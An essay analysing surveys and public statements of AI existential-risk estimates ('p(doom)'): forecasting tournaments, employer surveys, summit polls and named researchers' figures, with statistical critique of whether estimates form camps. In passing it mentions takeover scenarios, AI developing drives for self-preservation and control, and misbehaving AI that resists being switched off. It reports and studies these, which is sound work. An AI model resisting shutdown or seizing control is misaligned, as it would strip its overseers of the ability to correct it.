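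The word "drastically" also caused confusion. Bensinger said in the discussion that he would count losing 10% of the future's potential value as an existential catastrophe. Another reader pointed to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, in which the greater part of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. Bensinger had left the threshold vague because he expected most AI catastrophes to destroy nearly all the value, so the exact threshold wouldn't matter.

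Some comments in the spreadsheet show how much a person's estimate can depend on how they read the question. A respondent from FHI answered 50% to the misalignment question but said that 15% would fit a narrower reading better. Another from FHI would have moved from 56% to 38%, and one from MIRI from 96% to about 85%. These shifts are between 0.7 and 1.7 in log-odds. The largest is almost as big as the biggest gap between employers in the survey, which is 1.9, between the median at MIRI (70%) and the median at the other employers (26%).

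Respondents to the 2020 survey also disagreed about how an AI catastrophe would happen. They were asked to assume that one had occurred and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The scenarios included a single hostile superintelligence, several AI systems that seek influence, a war, and deliberate misuse. The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, but each scenario received at least 70% from at least one respondent. Two researchers who both put the total risk at 10% could therefore be worried about quite different scenarios. Respondents also rated their own confidence low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

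### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 grouped people by profession instead of employer. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

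The tournament ran from June to October, in four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

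The organisers could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction in 2100, so for such distant questions they paid people for accurately predicting what other participants would say. They also offered prizes for persuasive written arguments.

The table shows the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction.

| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
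|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 5.3 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 3.6 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 2.1 |

In percentage points, the gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates is wider for later dates, because both groups consider extinction within a few years extremely unlikely. But the gap narrows in log-odds, as the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about eight times for 2100.

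Neither median fits easily into the three camps. The median AI expert in the tournament gave an estimate of 3%, close to the optimists, but the question covered only extinction this century. Bensinger's respondents estimated a much broader outcome with no deadline, so one can't conclude that experts in general are less worried than the staff of FHI or OpenAI.

The gap between experts and superforecasters may also have come less from their professions than from who signed up. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI an existential threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually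 open to strange ideas. That's a reasonable guess, but participants took no personality test that could support it.

### Spread inside the groups

In 2026 a blogger re-analysed the tournament's raw data and found that people within each group differed far more than the groups' medians did. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one in a thousand and near certainty. Only the 15 experts on existential risk in general gave fairly similar estimates, and even those differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

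Comparing the range of estimates within a group to the gap between medians is a little unfair, because larger groups usually have wider ranges. The range can therefore exceed the gap even when two groups barely overlap. The blogger also worked with base-10 logarithms, which hide most of the disagreement among people with high estimates.

The finding holds in log-odds. According to another re-analysis, which gives the results as annual risks, the middle 90% of all participants' forecasts for 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. That range spans about 13 in log-odds, while the gap between the two medians is 2.1. In percentage points, the range spans 37 and the gap is 2.6.

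These figures allow a rough estimate of the between-group share. If everyone's log-odds form a bell curve, the two groups are the same size, and their averages differ by as much as their medians, the share is about 7%. The true figure is probably higher, because some superforecasters gave tiny estimates that would lower their average more than their median. But even if the averages differed by twice as much, the share would be only about a quarter. This calculation leaves out the seven forecasts of exactly zero, six of which came from superforecasters.

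So knowing whether a participant was a superforecaster or an expert would help little in guessing their estimate, whereas knowing that a respondent to Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI would have helped a great deal. This difference makes sense because MIRI is a small organisation whose founder is famous for a particular view of AI, while superforecasters qualify by being good at predicting elections and wars.

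### Four months of argument

The tournament's organisers had hoped that people with opposing views could persuade each other, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) described "minimal convergence of beliefs". The groups didn't move towards each other, and members of the same team remained far apart.

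Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing clues about the future as ideal Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on questions whose answers would come too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated other participants' long-range estimates.

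Bensinger's failed prediction looks like a similar mistake, since he worked at MIRI and expected more of the field to share MIRI's concern. But the reader who tried to predict his results guessed too low for all five employers. People on both sides seem to be bad at guessing what others in the field believe.

The lack of convergence may also have more mundane explanations. In the comments on the announcement, several participants blamed the format. They had argued in written threads with about a dozen people, most of whom they knew only by username. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. A superforecaster who took part complained elsewhere that the organisers had spread the discussion across too many questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few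 central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

The tournament was very different from working at MIRI or Anthropic, where people talk every day for years and care what their colleagues think of them. It is decent evidence that strangers won't agree about AI risk after a few months of reading each other's comments, but much weaker evidence about whether colleagues influence each other.

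Some of the agreement that did exist may have come from the reading material. The organisers gave participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of the seven entries were 5%. One critic suspected that the experts didn't dare stray far from that number. A participant who put the risk of extinction at 22% similarly suspected that many people took a published estimate of 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go above it.

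The organisers separately surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was six orders of magnitude lower when the survey asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect of question format would be weaker among the tournament's participants, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. He was probably right, but even a tenfold drop would be larger than the gap between the two groups' medians for 2100.

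### Which group was right so far?

All of these forecasts are now historical. Participants stopped updating them on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

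Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and the three benchmarks the institute examined (mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension), the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

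The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, climate technology and weapons. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

There was almost no correlation between participants' scores for accuracy so far and their estimates of risk by 2100. The people who had predicted the near future best did not consistently give high or low estimates, so the scores don't show whose long-range estimates deserve trust.

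The superforecasters' errors about AI progress may still matter, because their low estimates of extinction depended partly on expecting slow progress. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, compared with 9% for the experts. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, but it rose to 1% when the question assumed that AI would match or transform human work by 2070. Someone who gave those answers in 2022 and has since become convinced that such AI is coming soon ought to have raised their estimate. So the groups disagreed partly about when powerful AI would arrive, which could become clear long before 2100.

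### Newer data

No survey since Bensinger's seems to have published estimates of AI catastrophe by employer. Field surveyed AI experts more recently and found that those least familiar with basic AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. This suggests that familiarity with AI safety might explain people's estimates better than their employer or job title does. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

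Jacob Coxon made the best-known recent claim about differences between companies in his resignation posts, quoted by TechSpot. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them well but feel locked in a race. If he is right, the typical estimate should be clearly higher at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The 2021 survey can't test this, because it had only six respondents from OpenAI and none who named Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees were founding at the time. Bensinger had written to people who had recently left OpenAI, so a few of Anthropic's first employees may be among the 17 respondents who didn't say where they worked.

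## Do surveys of the field show separate peaks?

Surveys can show whether estimates cluster even if they don't ask people where they work. In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism polled people due to attend its Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders of work on existential risk. It asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 let it publish their answers. The question named no cause, so the estimates include nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, though most respondents probably had AI mainly in mind.

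The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%. The most common band was 20% to 29%, but nine people gave 70% or more. The organisers' write-up describes a long tail of high estimates and a "secondary cluster" at 50% and above. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted most of the write-up, and the organisers then checked it.

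### Can 59 answers show a second peak?

Higher estimates get steadily rarer in a tail, whereas a second peak follows a dip, with fewer people giving an estimate of 40%, for example, than 60%.

The top quarter of the answers starts at 50%, so at least 15 people belong to the supposed cluster. But their answers run from 50% to 95%, almost half the scale, with only about three people for every ten percentage points. That looks more like a tail than a cluster. Up to 14 people may have given estimates between 30% and 49%, a range less than half as wide, so the number of answers may not dip before 50%.

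A distribution with a single peak could produce much the same figures. For example, if the fraction of people with an estimate above *p* is (1 − *p*)^1.93, estimates are most common near zero and become steadily less common up to 100%.

| | Summit respondents | Falling curve |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Middle half | 14% to 50% | 14% to 51% |
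| Median | 25% | 30% |
| People at 70% or more, out of 59 | 9 | about 6 |

About 12% of random samples of 59 people from this curve would include nine or more who give at least 70%, so the nine at the Summit are not very surprising. The curve fits the low end badly, because it would put five or six people below 5%, where the Summit had nobody. A curve that peaks in the twenties and has a long tail would fit better, and it would still have only one peak.

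The Summit could still have included a second group. Nine people are far fewer than the 20 to 30 per group that simulation studies recommend, and the dip test often misses separate groups even in larger samples. A few people rounding to exactly 50% could also have created a false peak or hidden a gap between groups. The 59 answers show that these leaders disagree widely, but not whether their estimates form one peak or two.

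The respondents' comments suggest that a separate peak could also arise because people interpret the question differently. One respondent put human extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not even make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no humans of today's kind around. A third thought extinction quite likely if one sees progress itself as disempowering. As with Christiano's three figures, estimates could differ for this reason alone.

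They agreed more about when advanced AI would arrive. The organisers asked in which year there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. People who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected timing accounts for about 6% of the variance in risk estimates. The high estimates at the Summit therefore did not come only from people who thought such AI was close.

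### The echo chamber dispute

The critic who objected to the guest list accused the organisers of creating an echo chamber. He said they invited people partly for their shared ideas, told them to read memos by central members of that circle, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

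One organiser replied, agreeing that the guests leaned that way but saying this was fair for an event on existential risk. Richard Ngo answered that this missed the point, since MIRI, Pause AI and others outside the circle also care about existential risk. One attendee thought about two and a half of Ngo's five clusters were decently represented.

The organiser conceded that the memos had some influence but thought the critic exaggerated it. Soon after the memo platform opened, attendees' votes replaced the organisers' picks in deciding which memos came first, and some of the picks did worse in the voting than others. Many people had probably also completed the survey before reading the memos, though the organiser did not have full data on this.

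The memos explain the answers about priorities better than they explain the risk estimates. The critic's example was a set of memos about people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more resources into that danger. Such memos might also raise someone's estimate of permanent disempowerment, but less directly.

The guest list matters much more for the shape of the estimates. Nobody gave less than 5%, so the optimists were missing, and the survey can't show whether they form a separate peak. The size of the upper group also depends on who was invited. Ten more guests from MIRI or Pause AI who said 90% would have more than doubled the number of estimates at 70% or above.

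### Field's two viewpoints

Field reports that AI experts "cluster into two viewpoints". One group sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control without anyone intending it.

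The clusters in Field's survey are groups of statements, not people, so they are not direct evidence for two camps. Field asked 111 experts to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, then drew a network linking any two statements whose ratings had a correlation of at least 0.25. The "tool" statements are connected because people who agree with one are more likely to agree with the others.

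Correlations like these can arise without two distinct groups. Taller people tend to weigh more and have bigger feet, but most people are of middling size. In the same way, trust in off switches could rise gradually with the belief that AI is just a tool, with plenty of experts at every point along that range.

One can work out how far apart two groups would have to be to create such correlations. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and that within each group the answers to two statements are unrelated. If the groups' averages are *d* standard deviations apart on both statements, the correlation is

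r = d² / (d² + 4)

A correlation of 0.25 then requires a gap of only about 1.15 standard deviations between the two groups. Two equal bell curves begin to show separate peaks only at a gap of two standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. So even if two groups existed, a chart of the answers to a single statement might well show one peak. Adding up each person's answers would be a better test, because a gap of 1.15 on each of five statements would produce a combined gap of about 2.6. Field publishes correlations and averages, but not a chart of these totals.

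The averages show that many respondents hold parts of both views. Before any reading, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which belongs to the "agent" view, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, which belongs to the "tool" view. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. A risk can be both exaggerated and serious, so the two answers are compatible, but the overlap is hard to reconcile with two separate populations.

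Despite the paper's title, Field reports no p(doom) figures from respondents. They rated their agreement with statements and their familiarity with technical terms, and said how soon they wanted AGI (artificial general intelligence). An expert who strongly disagrees that catastrophic risks are overstated might put the risk at 5% or 90%, so one can't infer two clusters of probabilities from the two viewpoints.

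The survey is also weak evidence about safety researchers because so few took part. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. The published percentages fit a total of 86 people who gave a job, so the 9.3% who were safety researchers would be eight people. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, and 4.29 is 30/7), so those averages seem to come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers were recruited through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

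Those seven agreed less than the other groups that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. They were also much more doubtful that a misbehaving AI could simply be switched off. But seven people, mostly from one programme, can't show what safety researchers in general believe. The academics and industry staff differed little on either statement.

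Field also gave each participant one of four texts to read, including a summary of alignment worries by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that avoided existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to be confident that the reading had any effect. Field takes this resistance as evidence of robust worldviews, but the evidence is weak because only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 per text, and because people can resist changing their minds without belonging to a camp.

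### The 2023 survey of AI authors

In the autumn of 2023, a much larger survey did ask for probabilities. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. The survey predates most of the recent progress in AI, so its figures reflect what researchers thought then.

Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of the question about extinction. In one version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 people who answered this version.

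The mean of 16.2% is well above the median of 5%, so the distribution is lopsided. Half the respondents gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the mean that high. The typical AI researcher was therefore close to the optimists, but a large minority gave figures that would have been ordinary at the Summit.

That minority could be a separate group or the upper end of a single distribution. Two invented populations show why the mean and median can't distinguish between these possibilities.

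- In the first, everyone's log-odds form a single bell curve, centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 2.4.
- In the second, 62% of people say exactly 5% and the other 38% say exactly 34.5%.

Both groups have a median estimate of 5% and a mean of about 16%, and in both about 38% of people give at least 10%, even though the first is one population with a wide range of opinion and the second is two camps whose members agree perfectly. In the actual survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Like the median and mean, this share doesn't show whether respondents form camps.

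Other answers suggest a good deal of overlap. Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task would be. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely good ones. Most people on both sides were uncertain, so the responses look more like one broad spread than separate camps of believers and sceptics, though there could still be a small, confident group at either end.

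*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) plots the 1,321 answers beside those of 241 language models. The chart uses a logarithmic scale, which squeezes high estimates together, so a log-odds scale would be better for finding a camp of pessimists.

### Did the worried reply more often?

Critics thought the 2023 survey exaggerated concern. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined to answer because many took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she usually ignores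 requests for work from strangers, and suspected that junior people were more likely to respond.

If many people like Dietterich did not take part, the survey could be missing part of a peak near zero. Grace answers this kind of objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit at the questions about extinction. Among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%.

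The last point is the strongest, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey to promote their views on it. But it is a reason to trust the survey's median, not the shape of its distribution. If all the firm sceptics and an equal number of committed pessimists, all there were, had ignored the survey, the median would be unchanged but both outer peaks would be missing.

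About 85% of the people invited did not take part. A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that perhaps 10% of them declined because of their opinions, though she doubts the real figure is that high. Even if it were, and all of those people would have given lower estimates than any respondent, the median would fall only to about the 45th percentile of the present answers, provided the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The answer at that percentile is also 5%, according to AI Impacts, so the median would still be 5%. The effect on clusters would be larger, because these people would make up 8.5% of everyone invited and would create a clear spike at 0% if they all gave that answer.

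The unchanged 5% also shows that some respondents rounded. If the 45th percentile and the median are both exactly 5%, at least a twentieth of respondents must have given that number. Some of them presumably meant "unlikely, but not negligible" rather than one chance in twenty.

### Different invitations, different peaks

The choice of whom to invite can change the typical estimate more than any of these corrections. In March 2026 Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares, MIRI's president, polled an audience at Harvard before Soares gave a talk on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They adapted the 2023 question, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and had them choose from seven ranges instead of giving their own answers.

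| Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| 89 members of the Harvard audience, March 2026 | As for the AI authors, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

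Kestin and Soares point out that the people who attended an event with such a title were self-selected. About half of the audience worked outside academia, some of them in fields unrelated to science, and another 15% were retired, so their high estimates didn't come from working on AI safety. The added assumption and two years of rapid progress in AI probably raised the figures too.

A chart combining equal numbers of answers from these three surveys might well show peaks at about 5%, 25% and 50%. Those peaks would reflect differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked. This may partly explain the popular picture of camps, since people who follow the subject mostly see one group's figures at a time.

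Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also shows that results depend on who is recruited. Three quarters of its respondents gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. At most about half of the AI authors surveyed in 2023 gave a chance of 10% or more. Epoch loosely describes its respondents as junior AI professionals with views that are fairly common in the AI safety community.

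A survey with an open question can make the same profession appear largely unconcerned about extinction. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries wrote down what worried them most about AI. Their answers did not suggest a profession fixated on a long-term existential threat. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own. But the two surveys' findings can both be accurate. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about fraud or surveillance, because they think those are nearly certain to happen soon. The open question captures only each person's top worry, so the people who named something else are not a camp of optimists.

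Sandle (2026) reported on November 7, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that concern has spread well beyond safety campaigners, but it doesn't show where the researchers' probability estimates cluster. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may think that high enough to justify a pause, while someone who puts it at 50% may want a careful company to keep racing because a careless one would otherwise win. The Summit's attendees, whose median estimate was 25%, even leaned slightly towards spending less of the field's resources on the danger of AI taking over by itself. Some may have thought other dangers were more neglected, and the critic of the guest list noted that anyone who assumed a fixed budget had to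 choose less spending on something.

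## How close together are the published figures in each camp today?

Unlike most survey answers, public statements have names and dates attached. Readers can trace a figure to the person's own words and check what they were predicting, though those words are often vaguer than the figure.

### MIRI and those close to it

Soares's August 2025 estimate of "at least 95%" for extinction on current trends is the clearest recent number from MIRI, but it has no deadline. Two months later he made a claim with a deadline, saying it was a good bet that someone born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school, according to RNZ's *Feature interview* (2025).

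A child born that month would finish school around 2043. If nine in ten of the children whom AI doesn't kill finish school, the claim is true when the chance of AI killing the child by 2043 is above about 47%. Soares may well believe a much higher number, but someone who heard only this interview could reasonably place him near Christiano's 46%.

Uncertainty about timing may explain part of the difference. In the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares said superintelligence might arrive that year or take ten years, but probably wouldn't take twenty. He is much surer of the outcome than of the date, so his estimate depends a lot on whether the question has a deadline.

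Yudkowsky once gave a New York Times reporter a figure of 99.5%. Hinton has described Yudkowsky's estimate as 99.999%, but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects that figure because "five nines would constitute an insane degree of confidence". Roman Yampolskiy, a former research advisor to MIRI, has given figures from 99.9% to 99.999999% for the next hundred years. That range is 11.5 wide in log-odds, more than the distance between 1% and 99%. The two men's figures would look the same on an ordinary percentage chart, but much of Yampolskiy's range is above the 99.999% that Yudkowsky's own website calls insane.

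It is hard to say whether anyone now at MIRI puts the chance of catastrophe well below 90%. Three of the five MIRI respondents to Bensinger's 2021 survey did, but they answered anonymously, and the public numbers since then have come mainly from MIRI's two leaders. Estimates from former staff are more spread out. Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, said 85% in November 2024. Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, gave the figure that people now quote for the company camp, more than 10% within a decade.

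### The case against giving a number

Yudkowsky would rather nobody asked. In a 2025 thread on X, which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he complained that he had spent two decades trying to stop people from trading made-up AI timelines at parties, only for them to start trading p(doom) instead. He had five objections:

1. A useful estimate has to be conditional on what people do about the danger.
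2. People with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen.
3. The numbers are rough log-odds, and forcing intuitions into that form may distort them.
4. Most people lack the training in calibration that would make their number meaningful.
5. The number works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think about the facts.

The first objection matters most for sorting people into camps. A LessWrong commenter once put the chance that any human will be alive in a hundred years at 7%, but at 98% if MIRI controlled all AI research or if the research stopped. Depending on the condition, that person could be counted as a doomer at 93% or an optimist at 2%. According to the book's website, some people have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think it can but won't. If everybody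 mistakes the second group for the first, according to the site, high estimates could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Yudkowsky suggested asking instead for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Several LessWrong commenters thought this was no better. One asked whose policy he meant and why there had to be only one. Another objected that no policy is certain to prevent extinction, so the question still depends on an unstated probability. A third said it would be crazy to discuss AI takeover risk without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, especially for someone with views as strong as Yudkowsky's.

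Asking for a p(doom) number does draw out opinions that people otherwise keep to themselves. Another LessWrong commenter observed that many safety researchers seem cheerful and never mention how much danger they think everyone is in. If asked how high the risk is, they say "high", as a climate scientist would about climate change. *In partial defence of p(doom)* likewise treats the number as a way to start a conversation about reasons. Both points support asking for a number, but neither makes the answers comparable, which a chart of camps requires.

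People outside MIRI have also refused to give figures. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom). He said he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers implies they matter more than they do.

### Company safety staff

Of the statements made around Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, only Hubinger's includes a number. Coxon and Samuel Marks wrote only that AI "could" cause a catastrophe on that scale within a few years, which is consistent with believing the probability is 2% or 60%. Marks was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

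Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to 10% and said it applies to a future without proper safeguards, a condition that isn't in Hubinger's original post. Nolan called the figure close to the 10% chance that the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave of humanity losing control of advanced AI. But the resemblance doesn't mean much, because Hubinger's number is a minimum for the next ten years.

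The table adds other people who work or have worked at the three leading companies.

| Person | Date | Outcome and time limit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | above 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly"; no time limit | 25% |
| Benjamin Mann, Anthropic | July 2025 | Existential or extremely bad outcome; no time limit | 0–10% |
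| David Duvenaud, formerly Anthropic | April 2025 | "Doom"; no time limit | 85% |
| Jan Leike, then OpenAI, later Anthropic | 2023 | "Doom"; no time limit | 10–90% |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | She herself dies from AI before 2100 | about 20% |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | Extinction within about a year of human-level AI | 5–50% |

Amodei, Mann and Legg helped found their companies and are not safety staff in the ordinary sense. The others are safety researchers, including Duvenaud, who led a safety team at Anthropic.

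Some of these figures look further apart than they are. Hubinger and Amodei may hold the same view, because Hubinger's 11% covers only extinction within ten years, while Amodei's 25% covers everything that might go really badly at any time. Hubinger and Mann must disagree, unless one of them changed his mind in the fourteen months between their statements. Mann puts at most 10% on all existential outcomes, while Hubinger puts 11% on extinction alone within ten years.

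Duvenaud's figure is even further away, though he may be using a broad definition of doom. He co-wrote a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state bit by bit, without any AI seizing power. If he counts that as doom, his figure covers many more outcomes than an AI takeover alone.

Leike's range came from his interviewer, who had said that his own p(doom) was more than 10% and less than 90%. Leike replied that he would probably give the same range. This one safety researcher's range spans 4.4 in log-odds, slightly more than the gap between 20% and 95% that supposedly divides the company camp from MIRI. He may have been unsure, or he may not have wanted to be more specific.

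People who put the risk in the "tens of percent" therefore agree more on rejecting both extremes than on how likely catastrophe is. Someone at 10% sees catastrophe as an unlikely accident that good engineering might prevent, while someone at 85% expects it by default. They can work on the same safety team and sign the same letters, but they ought to disagree about whether their company should exist.

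OpenAI's safety staff have given almost no public estimates. The company's best-known figure comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman. The show notes of The Great Simplification's *Ep 203*, an interview with Soares, list Altman's "2 percent chance" of extinction beside Amodei's 25%, although the two were describing different outcomes. In October 2025 Altman would say only that the risk was big enough to take seriously.

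Some former OpenAI staff have been more forthcoming. Geoffrey Irving, who has also worked at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, assuming somebody builds superintelligence, and said the figure reflected his own uncertainty. As with many survey answers of 50%, it may be closer to "I don't know" than to a forecast. The same month, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years on safety research at OpenAI, gave 5% to 50%, depending on the definition of doom.

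All these people also have reasons to overstate or understate the danger. Simon Fraser University's chart marks those who build or fund AI systems as having a conflict of interest. The direction of the bias is unclear. Critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations, while Coxon alleges that senior staff play it down in the press.

Coxon is less likely to have been advertising Anthropic because he had less to gain than most. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. But four months isn't long to learn what the senior people at Anthropic privately believe, even for somebody who had worked at OpenAI. Axios offers some support, since its reporters had talked to dozens of insiders at both companies over several months and found them increasingly spooked. Nobody has published the numbers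 those insiders would give.

### Optimists

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1% in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. They argued that developers can inspect and adjust an AI's inner workings far more thoroughly than anyone can inspect or adjust a human mind. This reasoning makes them optimists, and their estimate follows from it.

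LeCun's estimate is harder to determine. Grey and Segerie list it as below 0.01%, but LeCun himself said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet this century at about one in a million. If LeCun accepts that figure, his own estimate must be at least a hundred times lower than the listed limit. His 2026 comparison with a "nuclear Holocaust" allows a much higher number, because a nuclear war is much more likely than a deadly asteroid. The two remarks are compatible because each gives only an upper limit, but they don't yield a usable estimate.

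In 2023, the software engineer Grady Booch compared the risk to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move to one corner and suffocate him. Taken literally, that probability is a decimal point followed by more than a trillion trillion zeros. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said 0% in 2024. Booch was presumably joking and Andreessen was presumably making a point, and neither had calculated anything. The policy analyst Dean Ball's figure of less than 0.1% sounds more like an estimate. He gave it in a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, who said above 90%.

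The people at the top of the optimists' range worked through the arguments in detail. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, set out to state all his assumptions. He assigned probabilities to eleven claims that would each undermine the case for doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that AI won't be a physical threat. The result was about 37.5%. He thought this was far too high, so he adjusted it downwards and published 2.76%. His follow-up, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gave an estimate more than six times as high, mostly because he changed his method, not because he had new evidence about AI.

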